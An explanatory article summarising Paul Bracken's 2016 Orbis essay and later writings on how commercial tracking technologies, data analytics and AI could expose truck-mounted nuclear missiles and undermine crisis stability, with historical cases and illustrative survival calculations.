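# Paul Bracken's 2016 Orbis article on the cyber threat to nuclear stability

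## Mobile missiles, nuclear retaliation and cyber worries before 2016

"The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability," by Paul Bracken, a professor of management and political science at Yale University, appeared in the spring 2016 issue of *Orbis*, the journal of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The article is mainly about mobile missiles, which are carried on and launched from road vehicles and survive by moving and hiding. Bracken argues that digital technologies, many of them built for business and policing, are making these missiles much easier to find. Several countries rely on these missiles for their nuclear deterrent, so his argument bears on whether they could still retaliate after an attack and how they and their enemies would behave in a crisis.

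Bracken took his doctorate in operations research, the mathematical study of how to allocate resources and run complicated systems. He also worked at the Hudson Institute under Herman Kahn, one of the best-known nuclear strategists of the Cold War, according to Air University Press's review of *The Second Nuclear Age*. His first major book, *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), covered the people, procedures, warning sensors and communications that governments use to direct nuclear weapons. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called it "probably the single most important book" on nuclear weapons in recent years. Bracken's main worry in the book was that both superpowers had connected their warning systems so closely to their weapons that an alarm in one place could set off reactions everywhere else, much as railway timetables and mobilization plans had carried Europe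 into war in 1914.

Bracken's 1988 chapter *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* restated the case with examples. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed, and American commands received a false report of a missile attack. Crews readied about a hundred B-52 bombers for takeoff, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post left its base in Hawaii. Bracken did not expect a single fault like this to start a war, because layers of checks catch isolated errors. He worried about two forces on alert, each watching the other. In April 1978 two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft. Soviet sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines withdrew. In a real crisis, he argued, each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, until leaders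 saw only a choice between striking first and striking second.

Bracken (2012), in *The Second Nuclear Age*, applied these concerns to a world with more nuclear powers. The title is his name for the period after the Cold War, in which many states hold nuclear weapons and two blocs no longer dominate. In a talk on the book that December, Bracken said the triggers of a future nuclear war were in Tel Aviv, Islamabad and Pyongyang, and possibly one day in Tehran. These governments have small arsenals, which matters for what follows.

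### Why a nuclear force has to survive an attack

Nuclear deterrence depends less on how many weapons a country owns than on how many would survive an enemy attack. Strategists call the ability to absorb a first attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons second-strike capability. Bracken gave the standard account in his 2017 essay *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*, published in The Strategy Bridge. An attacker who cannot expect to destroy every missile must expect some to be fired in retaliation, and that prospect deters the attack.

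Small arsenals depend heavily on staying hidden, and a modest improvement in an enemy's ability to find them can greatly change their odds of surviving an attack. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. Two survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. Hardly any government would risk retaliation against its cities on those odds. If the chance of destroying each missile rises to 99 percent, the attack disarms the country completely about 82 times in 100. A country with 100 missiles facing that same attacker would still keep at least one in roughly 63 cases out of 100. In a real attack, the missiles' fates would not be independent, since many would survive together if the attacker's whole search system failed.

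Once a force is vulnerable, both sides have a reason to shoot early. The stronger side may hope to avoid or at least reduce retaliation. The weaker side knows this, so it may fire its missiles before it loses them, or let junior commanders launch them in case headquarters is destroyed. Each side's fear then increases the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The opposite is crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first.

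### Hiding and hardening

A force can survive by being hard to find or by being hard to destroy. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a book-length report, sorted the main forces of the Cold War along these lines:

| Force | Finding it | Destroying it once found |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in underground silos | Easy | Hard |
| Missile submarines at sea | Hard | Easy |
| Bombers dispersed or on airborne alert | Hard | Easy |

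Missile silos do not move, and each superpower had years to locate the other's. Spy satellites photographed them from the early 1960s. Soviet analysts also searched congressional testimony for large construction budgets in remote parts of Montana and Wyoming, and agents could talk to local contractors. But reinforced concrete protected each missile unless a warhead landed very close, and few warheads of the 1960s were that accurate. The silos were also far enough apart that one warhead could destroy one silo at most.

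A depth charge or torpedo could sink a submarine, but the Soviet navy could cover only a small part of the ocean in which American submarines patrolled. Polaris, the first American force of missile submarines, therefore gave the United States a secure second strike. Bombers were easy to find and destroy at their home bases but very hard to track once dispersed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force moved some of them to alternate airfields, including Logan Airport in Boston. By Bracken's account, that was the only time it carried out its full plan for dispersal and airborne alert. The operation was costly, dangerous and exhausting for the crews, and Soviet intelligence was likely to notice it.

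None of these protections was permanent. By the 1980s guidance had improved so much that a single warhead could destroy a silo, and a single missile could carry eight to twelve warheads. In theory, one missile could destroy eight to twelve others. Bracken points out that experts disagreed sharply over whether Soviet missiles were that accurate, but that the possibility alone drove a large American buildup.

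Nearly all of a truck-mounted missile's protection comes from the enemy not knowing where it is, so it depends on concealment even more than a submarine does. Its container keeps out rain and dust, but a rifle bullet can go through it. The vehicle, called a transporter erector launcher, has to stop, steady itself and raise the missile upright before firing.

### The lesson of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War against an American-led coalition, Iraq fired Scud missiles, 42 by Bracken's count, at Israel, which its army was too far away to reach. The missiles were unguided, carried conventional explosives and did little damage, but neither the United States nor Israel could find the launch trucks before they fired. Meanwhile, American laser-guided bombs and cruise missiles destroyed nearly all of Iraq's fixed targets. Iraq also had a chemical warhead for the Scud, though no nuclear one, and American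 and Israeli officials had to consider what a different payload would have done.

Bracken treats the war as the start of a worldwide move to mobile missiles, because it showed that American precision weapons could hit almost any fixed target. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and his own history supplies other causes. Satellite navigation soon made cruise missiles quicker to aim, which strengthened the case for mobility. The collapse of the Soviet Union put launcher technology on the market. Russian engineers sold their knowledge abroad, and China, he writes, bought launch vehicles designed for the Soviet SS-20 missile. Missiles also suited governments that could not run a modern air force, with its pilots, spare parts and layers of command. In 1967 Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, and by Bracken's account President Nasser did not find out for two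 days.

By 2016, North Korea, India and Pakistan relied on mobile missiles for nuclear deterrence. Israel and Iran also had them, though Iran had no nuclear weapons. Russia and China had moved part of their intercontinental missile force onto vehicles. *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), Bracken's summary of the *Orbis* article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes such missiles as the "bedrock of deterrence" for the new nuclear states of East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. These states placed more confidence in the Iraqi case than it justified. Iraq had hidden its missiles from the sensors of 1991, in a war without nuclear weapons. That success did not guarantee that hiding would work against the sensors of 2016.

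The United States is the exception because it never based its intercontinental missiles on vehicles, though it stationed short-range mobile missiles in Europe during the Cold War. It came close with the MX, a large missile that planners first considered putting on railway cars, trucks or barges on the Great Lakes. They settled on moving the missiles around in Utah so that Soviet planners could not tell where they were. The United States dropped the plan because of its cost and local opposition.

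In a 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge, Bracken gives a different reason for the American choice, which is that mobile missiles are inherently vulnerable. Kahn had made the same point as early as 1960. A silo crew can receive its launch order over a buried cable. A crew on the road also needs to know where to go and which target its new position covers, and this information usually travels by radio, which an enemy can intercept. Moving parts wear out, convoys need guards, and governments facing that expense are tempted to cut the exercises that would teach crews how to cope when something breaks. The two explanations are compatible, but they do not matter equally in every case, since the MX plan got a long way despite problems that everyone knew about. The United States could also turn down mobile missiles because its submarines were safe whatever happened to its silos, while Pakistan and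 North Korea had no comparable fleet.

### What "cyber threat" meant by 2015

Most people writing about cyber threats to nuclear weapons in these years worried about computer intrusions, not truck-mounted missiles. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, had damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, showing that code could wreck machinery in a plant with no connection to the internet. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that highly sophisticated attacks might threaten American nuclear weapons too. In April 2015 a commission of Global Zero, a disarmament group, asked whether hackers could fake the signs of an incoming attack or send launch orders to missile crews, perhaps with an insider's help. The commission estimated that about 1,800 American and Russian weapons were on high alert, a status that would leave little time to discover a deception.

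The British political scientist Andrew Futter published on the problem in 2015 and 2016. His paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016), separates enabling attacks from disabling ones. An enabling attack is meant to cause a launch or an explosion. The intruder might break into the weapon's controls, send a forged order to its crew, or "spoof" an early-warning system by feeding it false data so that it reports an attack. A disabling attack is meant to stop a force from working. The intruder might sabotage the weapons, blind the radars and satellites that give warning, cut the links that carry orders, or steal details of how the system operates in order to defeat it later.

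The distinction matters because governments want nuclear command and control to ensure that weapons always work when leaders order their use and never go off otherwise, and these goals are hard to meet together. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Enabling attacks threaten the "never" requirement, and disabling attacks threaten the "always" requirement. The remedies also conflict. Slower launch procedures give officers time to spot a forged order or a false alarm, but a government that fears losing contact with its missiles will be reluctant to adopt them.

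Much of Futter's evidence consists of accidents. In 1979 a technician at the North American air defence command loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and missile bases across the United States went on alert. In October 2010 the Air Force lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles because of a dislodged circuit card. Futter borrows the computer scientist Peter Neumann's argument that someone could often cause on purpose what can happen by accident. This is a fair reason for concern, but it does not show that any outsider had the access needed to do it. The nearest thing to a deliberate case involved air defences. Israel allegedly used a computer program against Syrian radar in 2007 so that its aircraft could bomb a suspected nuclear site.

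Futter judged espionage by far the largest part of the problem, thought that hacking directly into weapons software would probably be very difficult, and considered talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" overblown. In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) reported that senior American defence officials were themselves considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems to stop missiles before launch.

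Others doubted that the danger was serious. In *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Deterrence*, Caylor (2016), an American officer at the Air Command and Staff College, argued that US nuclear weapons are not online, that their control systems have unusual designs, and that people check every important step. Caylor added that only a state would have the resources for a serious attack, and that no state could count on complete success. Being offline is weaker protection than it looks, since the Natanz plant was not online either. The point about complete success repeats the second-strike argument, which is strong against an attacker who has only malware.

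Caylor extended the argument to stolen secrets, writing that even good intelligence on where a country stores its nuclear weapons could not remove the risk of the destruction that a handful of them might cause. That is hard to dispute for a force as large as the American one, with submarines at sea. It is much less certain for a country with a few dozen missiles on trucks, if an enemy can follow the trucks after they leave the garage.

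## The 2016 article: how digital tracking exposes mobile missiles

Bracken argues in the *Orbis* article that an enemy will increasingly be able to follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles. According to the abstract of *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability*, "cyber war technologies are spilling over into precision strike and nuclear mission areas". Bracken attributes the growing danger to long-standing problems with mobile missiles and to new technologies, usually left out of strategic assessments, that can exploit those problems. These technologies include big data analytics, which searches for patterns in very large collections of records, and computer vision, which recognizes objects in images. The account below is based on the abstract and Bracken's April 2016 summary for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, with some details from his later work.

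Bracken uses "cyber" more broadly than the writers who worried about forged launch orders, to cover license plate readers, camera networks and data analysis as well as malicious software. The article is therefore much more about finding missiles than about breaking into the systems that command them. Command and control matters to the argument because a mobile force has to communicate, and an enemy can use its communications to find it.

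Bracken also separates accuracy, the ability to hit a known point, from search, the ability to find the target. Better accuracy made missile silos vulnerable in the 1980s but did little against truck-mounted missiles that an attacker couldn't locate. He wants assessments of the nuclear balance to count improvements in search as well.

### What a missile convoy has to do

Mobile missiles are exposed partly by new technology and partly by old weaknesses. Bracken's summary starts with the old weaknesses, which Kahn described in 1960 in a section of *On Thermonuclear War* called "Problems of Mobile Systems". Each time a missile moves, its crew needs orders and new aiming data, and the new position needs spare parts and technicians.

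Most countries keep warheads apart from missiles to prevent an accidental or unauthorized launch, so a second crew has to bring the warhead to the launcher. A guard force also follows in its own vehicles. In his 2020 report, Bracken adds that the warhead crews are usually elite units with a separate chain of command. The two chains have to coordinate to bring missile and warhead together before a launch, which requires still more messages.

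Roads limit where all these vehicles can go. A large launcher may be too tall for an overpass or too heavy for a highway, and rain can turn a forest track to mud. In Cold War Europe, NATO missile crews could not choose their routes or turns. If an accident blocked the highway, they waited while headquarters worked out another way. A searcher therefore has to watch an area much smaller than the whole country, and can also look for the burst of communication that follows every departure from the plan. If a support truck slides into a ditch, the crew has to describe the problem, ask for a wrecker and get new instructions. Crews with little practice will ask more questions.

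Analysts disagree about how much a convoy transmits. The CIA's declassified *Soviet SS-20 IRBM Equipment Update* recorded four new mobile radio systems that the Soviet Union had deployed with its SS-20 missile units since 1980. Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022) says Russia's present launchers also have to stay in contact with nuclear command to exchange information. But at the end of the Cold War the analyst Michael Brower wrote that Soviet mobile missiles "would emit radio signals rarely, if at all". Long and Green reject that judgment in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, citing heavy American spending on signals intelligence against these missiles.

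The radio equipment shows that Soviet commanders expected to communicate, but it does not show how often the crews transmitted. A crew can receive a broadcast launch order without transmitting, so the order need not reveal the crew's location. The crew risks detection when it sends position reports, requests help, or makes arrangements with the warhead unit by radio. A well-drilled force with fixed routes could send far fewer of these messages. Bracken's claim that convoys cannot stay silent is strongest for a hurried dispersal by a poorly trained force, and weaker for a practiced crew waiting in a forest.

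### From signals to a strike

Radio is only one source. Bracken's summary lists devices that police forces and shops already used in 2016, and suggests how an intelligence service might use them:

| Device | Civilian use | Possible use against a missile force |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic license plate reader | Checks thousands of plates in minutes against a police list | Follows convoy vehicles |
| Fake phone tower, such as the Sting Ray | Tricks phones into revealing where they are | Follows technicians, commanders or political leaders |
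| Networked security camera | Watches streets and buildings | Shows passing vehicles to whoever hacks the network |
| Radio beacon | Detects a shopper's phone in an aisle | Detects a crew member's phone on a road |

Satellites, drones and agents with camera phones also provide tracking data. Few of the devices have to detect the missile itself, since a fuel truck or a repair technician may reveal its location. A government can forbid its crews to carry phones, but Bracken doubts that soldiers in their teens and twenties would all obey. North Korea had about five million cell phones in 2019.

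Bracken's most elaborate example is the beacon, a small transmitter used in stores. When a shopper walks past the mouthwash, the beacon contacts an app on the shopper's phone, perhaps one that arrived hidden inside a game. The app looks up the shopper's buying habits in a remote database, and a discount coupon appears within seconds. In the military version, agents place beacons along roads and the hidden app is on a crew member's phone. When the phone passes, the beacon alerts a database of available weapons, which directs a drone or cruise missile to the spot or sets off a mine that agents have planted. This needs a good deal of luck or preparation, because someone has to get the app onto the right phone, the soldier has to bring the phone and leave it on, and the convoy has to take a road with a beacon.

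Bracken calls data analytics the "linchpin" because scattered sightings are of little use by themselves. He compares them to the occasional lucky detection of a submarine in the Cold War, which was never enough to support a first strike. Data fusion can make such sightings much more useful by combining reports from many sensors into one estimate of where a target is. Suppose analysts put the chance that a convoy is in a certain district at 1 percent. Then they get three reports: a jump in radio traffic, a fuel truck on a hacked camera and a technician's phone. Each report is four times as likely if a convoy is there as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99, a probability of about 39 percent, which is high enough to justify sending a drone. But if one decoy convoy produced all three reports, they count as only one, and the probability is about 4 percent.

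The attacker also uses these estimates to decide where to look next. Bracken borrows this idea from car insurers, who use small sensors to measure a driver's speed, braking and night driving, and then estimate the chance of an accident and the likely payout. A missile would likewise have a "risk", the probability of finding it in a given place, and an "importance", which depends on its payload and how fast it can move away. The attacker sends drones and other sensors to the most promising areas, followed by cruise missiles, aircraft or saboteurs, which receive new instructions as the targets move.

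Speed matters because a sighting is soon out of date. A truck that can travel at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 35 square kilometers after five minutes, and about 1,250 after half an hour, though roads limit where it can go. Some weapons make up for an imprecise location. According to Bracken, a cluster bomb can scatter 200 to 500 small explosives over a wide area, and nuclear blast can overturn even very heavy trucks at a fairly low pressure.

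### Testing the business analogies

Bracken draws his main models from commerce. Uber sends cars to parts of a city before they get busy, FedEx moves aircraft to the hubs where it expects more packages, and airport hotels raise their prices when a storm is coming. Each business forecasts demand and adjusts before it arrives. In the military version, "demand" means areas likely to contain missiles, and the attacker searches them more intensively during an exercise or crisis, or after a tip from a spy.

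These comparisons show that organizations can combine ordinary technologies into a system that reacts within seconds. They are weaker evidence of how well such a system would work against an opponent. An Uber passenger wants the driver to find them, FedEx labels its own packages, and an insured driver agrees to carry the sensor. But a missile crew hides, and its government can send out decoys. Police work is a closer parallel because suspects also hide, but the police operate on their own streets with their own cameras.

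Companies also get constant feedback. Uber learns within minutes whether it sent enough cars to a district, and it can try again the next evening. Bracken himself says that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. An intelligence service can study exercises, but it has no record of a full dispersal, the event it most needs to predict.

Mistakes also matter far more in disarming an enemy than in insurance. An insurer can misjudge thousands of drivers and still make money if its averages are right, but a government planning to disarm an enemy has to be right about almost every missile on the same day. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) identifies this as a key obstacle, since an attacker would have to find and track all of a country's mobile launchers in time.

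Bracken anticipates some of this. He writes that building such a system would take years of dedicated work, as it did at Walmart and Amazon. Years of watching could reveal garages, favored routes and the habits of support crews, but they would also give the other side time to change its routes and practice with decoys. He also argues that a convoy cannot avoid giving off signals, so the searcher does not need its cooperation. That answers the objection about consent, but a signal from one convoy reveals little about where the others are. The analogies are good reason to expect search to get better and cheaper, but they don't show how close to complete it can become.

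### How many launchers would survive

Extending the earlier example of 20 missiles to larger forces shows why completeness matters so much. In this illustration, which uses numbers that are not Bracken's, a country has either 40 or 80 launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 40 launchers: average survivors | 40 launchers: chance that none survives | 80 launchers: average survivors | 80 launchers: chance that none survives |
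|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 4 | 1.5 percent | 8 | 0.02 percent |
| 98 percent | 0.8 | 45 percent | 1.6 | 20 percent |

If the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each launcher rises from 90 to 98 percent, its chance of destroying all 40 rises from about 1.5 percent to about 45 percent. Doubling the force to 80 launchers lowers that chance to about 20 percent. This is a simple reason to expect an arms race, though it assumes that the attacker can search for 80 launchers as well as it can for 40.

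The 98 percent figure is also very hard to reach. A strike might depend on four steps in turn: a sensor detects the launcher, analysts identify it, the report is still fresh when the weapon arrives, and the weapon works. For the strike to succeed 98 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. Even a 90 percent overall chance would require about 97.4 percent at each step.

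Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because launchers travel and park in groups. According to *A note on mobile missiles* (2021), Russian regiments of nine missiles normally go on patrol together, divided into three battalions that travel separately. If the 40 launchers in the example move in ten convoys of four, and finding a convoy means destroying all of it, then a 90 percent chance of finding each convoy still leaves four survivors on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 1.5 percent to about 35 percent. Hobson's *The ICBM Basing Question* (1991) similarly concludes that mobile missiles are stable if they spread out randomly over large areas, but not if they bunch together.

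The launchers' chances of survival are also linked because they all depend on how well the attacker's system works. In an extreme case, the system might work perfectly nine times in ten and fail completely the tenth, perhaps because the defender has fed it false data. An average of four launchers would still survive, but the attack would disarm the country 90 percent of the time and leave all 40 missiles ready to retaliate the other 10 percent. The average alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk a leader would be taking.

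The leader also could not know in advance which of these cases applied. Kahn warned in 1960 that the results of attacks are "not really mathematically predictable" (quoted in Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). He thought nobody could accurately calculate the best and worst outcomes, even with tested missiles. That uncertainty should make a cautious government hesitate to attack. It is less reassuring to the government whose missiles are at risk, which cannot calculate the odds either and may assume the worst.

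### The consequences Bracken draws

The first danger is that dispersing mobile missiles could set off the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Missiles in their garages are close together and easy to hit, so a worried government will want to send them out. But the departure is hard to hide, and an enemy may take it for preparation to fire. *A note on mobile missiles* estimates that only about 20 percent of Russia's regiments are normally on patrol or at field positions, so most of the force would be leaving at once. Some governments may also move missiles deliberately as a threat. Bracken mentions this among the pressures that the United States and its allies could face in the seas around China.

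Bracken's second concern is the order in which an attacker might use its weapons. Because launch trucks are so fragile, conventional missiles or bombs could destroy many of them. The attacker could then destroy any survivors with nuclear weapons, or threaten to unless the other side surrendered. Bracken's summary presents this as a choice about sequence, which he thinks studies of regional military balances rarely consider. In the example above, a conventional attack that destroyed 90 percent of the launchers, followed by nuclear strikes on four-fifths of the rest, would destroy 98 percent in total. But the surviving crews would know that the attack had begun and could fire before the nuclear strikes arrived, so starting with conventional weapons could bring on nuclear retaliation even if it looked safer to the attacker.

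Bracken uses the events of 1983 to show that such fears can matter without a war. Multiple-warhead missiles, better accuracy and plans for missile defense had together given the United States the theoretical potential for a successful first strike, which by his account it had not had since the 1950s. President Reagan was also pressing the Soviet Union hard. Soviet leaders believed that an American nuclear attack was possible and took several dangerous steps to alert their forces. Bracken thinks the risk of nuclear war rose as a result, and he blames the combination of political and technological change.

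The comparison is useful because it applies even if tracking doesn't work, as long as a government believes it might. It also shows why technology alone is a poor predictor of alarm, since the same weapons would have caused less of it during the détente of the 1970s. Bracken expects today's problem to be harder to manage because nine states now have nuclear weapons, whereas in the Cold War two governments could bargain with each other and restrain their allies.

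Bracken also thinks treaties are less likely to help. Cold War agreements limited missiles and missile defenses, which had no commercial market, but cameras, phones, drones and data analysis are central to modern business. He considers it "essentially impossible to corral these". No government would give up traffic cameras to protect another country's missiles, and an inspector could hardly tell a program that tracks delivery vans from one that tracks launchers.

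Bracken still sees a place for arms control in a broader sense, and suggests that the major powers could pursue common interests. Rules for the missiles themselves would be easier to write than rules for the sensors. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, set a precedent by requiring road-mobile missiles to be based only in restricted areas, though *A note on mobile missiles* finds that this did not change how they were deployed. Such a rule would be risky for a small nuclear state, because it would also show an enemy where to start looking.

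## From cyber to artificial intelligence: Bracken's argument from 2017 to 2026

Bracken returned to mobile missiles in a short essay in January 2017, a book-length report in 2020 and a commentary in September 2026. He kept his central claim that governments can combine ordinary digital tools to track targets that used to survive by moving. But with each publication he gave artificial intelligence a larger role and listed more dangers.

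### Faster reactions and larger arsenals

In his 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge, Bracken rejects a common reading of the cyber threat, writing that the hunt for mobile missiles "isn't about hacking a missile's control system", an idea he likens to magic dust. He repeats the 2016 argument about hacked cameras, license plate readers and beacons. One new piece of evidence is a US Navy test of more than a hundred autonomous drones, each the size of a soda bottle. The testers had painted them orange, but a television crew still couldn't follow them with standard video cameras and had to bring in high-speed ones from golf tournaments. Drones this hard to see would suit a searcher, because a missile crew that notices them will change its habits. But such small drones might not be able to stay with a convoy for long.

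AI comes up only briefly, as translation software. A sports team had reportedly switched on the microphones in its fans' phones, and Bracken suggests that an intelligence service could listen to missile technicians in the same way and use the software to translate what they said.

The larger addition is the risk of accidental war. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States needed many hours, and sometimes days, to develop its photographs of Soviet missiles, rush them to the White House and decide what to do. A country hunting truck-mounted missiles has to act much faster, so it connects its sensors closely to its weapons and shortens every step in between. Bracken calls this tight coupling. He made a similar argument in 1983 about warning systems and forces on alert, and now applies it to the search for missiles. Delay hinders the search, but it also gives people time to catch a false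 report. A government could keep that safeguard by requiring human approval for every strike, though some targets would then get away.

Bracken also argues that better tracking undermines minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough nuclear weapons to threaten unacceptable retaliation. A government with a small force could respond with decoys and other tricks, but it would struggle to prove that they work, since an enemy that had discovered the plan would keep quiet. Military leaders are therefore likely to prefer more missiles. This is a plausible account of what generals want, though extra missiles would not necessarily solve the problem.

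### The missile as a customer

By 2020 AI had become central to Bracken's argument. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, he borrows several ideas from the business courses he taught at Yale, starting with the "touchpoint". In marketing, a touchpoint is any contact between a company and a customer, such as an advertisement, a store visit or an app. In Bracken's version, the missile is the customer and a foreign intelligence service is the company. A satellite photograph of the launcher and a signal from a mechanic's phone are both touchpoints.

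Bracken found at least 25 touchpoints and put 20 of them in a diagram. Only four of those 20 existed in the Cold War, when contact with Soviet missiles was occasional and the information was often a day or two old. Some of the newer ones identify people. In 1998 Indian physicists wore false beards and hats to hide that they were gathering for a nuclear test, a disguise that facial recognition might now defeat. Other touchpoints identify vehicles by methods such as sound. Investigators have used microphones to match boat engines to those of known drug smugglers, and the same method could pick out a missile truck.

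Several touchpoints reveal how ready a force is, even if they don't show where it is. Hacked maintenance records with long gaps between oil changes suggest the launchers rarely leave their garages. Hard braking and very slow left turns suggest a new driver. If license plate readers record crew members' own cars converging on a base, the searcher may have several hours' warning before any launcher moves.

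The 25 touchpoints are not all independent, though. Phone hacks, beacons and location tracking all depend largely on somebody in the convoy carrying a phone, so enforcing a ban on phones would weaken several touchpoints at once. Bracken does not claim that any one technology will always find a missile.

Bracken's argument about the volume of data is stronger. He estimates that perhaps 20,000 people work in the missile program of a country like North Korea or Pakistan, including guards and support staff. The 2015 hack of the US government's personnel office exposed about 20 million records. A database of 20,000 people is easy to store and search, but in a closed country it would be much harder to find out who those people are and which phones and cars they use.

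### What AI does in the hunt

Touchpoints are useful only if their information reaches someone who can act on it. Bracken calls the links that carry it "information chains". Traditionally they ran to a headquarters, but a camera or drone can now do some of the analysis itself and send only the result, which gives the enemy fewer transmissions to detect. These links are also a weakness for the searcher. An enemy once had to attack an army division to disrupt its communications, but it can now attack the satellites and fiber lines that carry the division's data to the cloud.

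A "value chain" is the whole sequence of activities through which an organization produces something. Bracken divides the hunt into five:

| Activity | In the hunt for mobile missiles |
|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors, hackers and spies gather reports |
| Fusion | Software combines the reports into one picture |
| Assessment | Officers and political leaders judge what it means |
| Distribution | Commanders and weapons receive the target's location |
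| Operations | Forces attack, raise their readiness or send a political signal |

In 2016 Bracken relied on data analytics to combine scattered sightings. Now he also wants AI to "aim" the sensors. If North Korea calls up missile specialists, for example, the system might send drones to their bases, point hacked cameras at nearby roads and raise the readiness of its own side's forces. He expects the gains to come from connecting many imperfect sensors and passing their reports along faster, not from a single super-sensor that can see into every tunnel.

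His best evidence comes from cruise missiles. By the early 2000s American cruise missiles were so accurate that another meter or two of precision was hardly worth paying for. But in Afghanistan it took 24 to 48 hours to hit a target after finding it, partly because officials in Washington had to review the risk to civilians, and by then the target had often left. Automated checks against databases of sensitive buildings and a simpler review cut the time to an hour or less, without any change to the missile itself.

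The military gained that time mainly by shortening human review. A mistake in Afghanistan could kill bystanders, but a mistaken strike on nuclear missiles could start a nuclear war. Bracken recognizes the problem and recalls that President Eisenhower insisted on approving every U-2 spy plane flight over the Soviet Union, partly to avoid flights at politically sensitive moments. Bracken thinks AI could take over the assessment stage, but he says senior political leaders must be able to intervene. He doesn't work out how a president could do so in a system built to strike within minutes.

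### Accuracy, search and the max-min model

Bracken revives max-min theory, a 1960s method for allocating weapons, to describe the rivalry over years. Two rivals take turns investing. The first builds a nuclear force, knowing that the second will see it and choose the most damaging response. The first should therefore choose the force that leaves it with the most surviving weapons after that response, maximizing its minimum. The second can spend on accuracy, search or both.

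Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. Lethality rises with the inverse square of this distance:

lethality ∝ 1 / CEP²

Halving the CEP from 200 meters to 100 therefore quadruples lethality, because the warheads now fall within a quarter of the area. Lethality here is an index, so the chance of destroying the target does not itself quadruple. If a weapon destroys anything within a distance R, a standard approximation for that chance is:

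P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, P is 50 percent. Halving the CEP raises P to about 94 percent. But the attacker also has to find the target, so its overall chance of success is P multiplied by the chance of finding it. If it finds only 5 percent of the missiles, halving the CEP raises its overall chance from 2.5 percent to 4.7 percent. Finding half the missiles at the original accuracy would raise it to 25 percent.

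The case for investing in search is even stronger against launch trucks. Because the trucks are fragile, R may already be several times the CEP. If R is three times the CEP, the weapon has a 99.8 percent chance of destroying a truck that has been located, so more accuracy adds almost nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the turns work. A country can afford either 100 missiles in silos or 50 on trucks. Its rival can afford to improve either accuracy or search. The table gives the number of missiles that would survive an attack:

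| Force | Rival invests in accuracy | Rival invests in search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles in silos | 10 | 60 |
| 50 missiles on trucks | 45 | 20 |

If the country builds silos, the rival will choose accuracy and leave it with 10 missiles. If it builds trucks, the rival will choose search and leave it with 20, so trucks are the better choice. The order of investment matters, because if the rival had to invest first, it would choose accuracy, and the country could build trucks and keep 45. If new technology improved search so much that only 5 of the 50 truck-mounted missiles survived, silos would become the better choice. If the country stayed with trucks, it would need 200 of them to have 20 survivors again, assuming the same share survived.

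Bracken prefers this model to standard theories of nuclear stability because they omit reconnaissance. He argues that the model describes the past two decades of American and North Korean behavior fairly well. But it assumes that each side can see what the other has built. The United States can observe North Korea's reactors and missile tests, but North Korea cannot easily observe American search because, as Bracken stresses, much of it consists of algorithms and databases inside buildings, where they cannot be seen from above. A government that has to guess may assume the worst and build more missiles than it needs. This possibility supports his prediction of an arms race but makes the model less useful for planning one's own force.

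Bracken also argues that the race might continue even if tracking works less well than hoped, because the major powers want to avoid falling behind in military AI as well as to destroy particular missiles, and the hunt gives them a clear task on which to develop the technology. The United States also faces an awkward choice. An all-out effort against North Korea would produce sensors that could also threaten Chinese and Russian mobile missiles, while making no effort would mean accepting that North Korea could devastate American cities.

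### Dispersal as a signal

In 2016 Bracken worried that a government might disperse its missiles to protect them and frighten its enemy into attacking. In 2020 he gave much more attention to governments that disperse missiles to frighten others. North Korea might never fire a nuclear missile, knowing that the United States would destroy the country in response, but it might still move its missiles to win a concession. Bracken thinks that such moves are much more likely than a surprise attack and that governments have hardly studied them.

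He points to earlier cases. By his account, South Africa planned in the 1980s to move its six atomic bombs so that the United States would notice. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israel staged movements of its nuclear weapons so that American satellites would detect them. Better surveillance helps a weak state in such cases, because the state can be fairly sure that its signal will be noticed.

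Dispersal also involves a series of decisions, each more dangerous than the last:

1. Send the missiles out of their garages.
2. Send the warheads out separately, under their own guards.
3. Shorten the distance between missiles and warheads, which a rule might set at anywhere from half a kilometer to five.
4. Fit the warheads to the missiles.
5. Send the codes that unlock the warheads.
6. Authorize crews to fire if they lose contact with headquarters.

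A government could go further and order its crews to fire unless they receive a coded message at set intervals, perhaps every two hours. An enemy might detect signs of each step, and may mistake a leader who intends to stop at the first step for one who is preparing to take the last. Third countries may also react, and Bracken warns that alerts could spread beyond the region.

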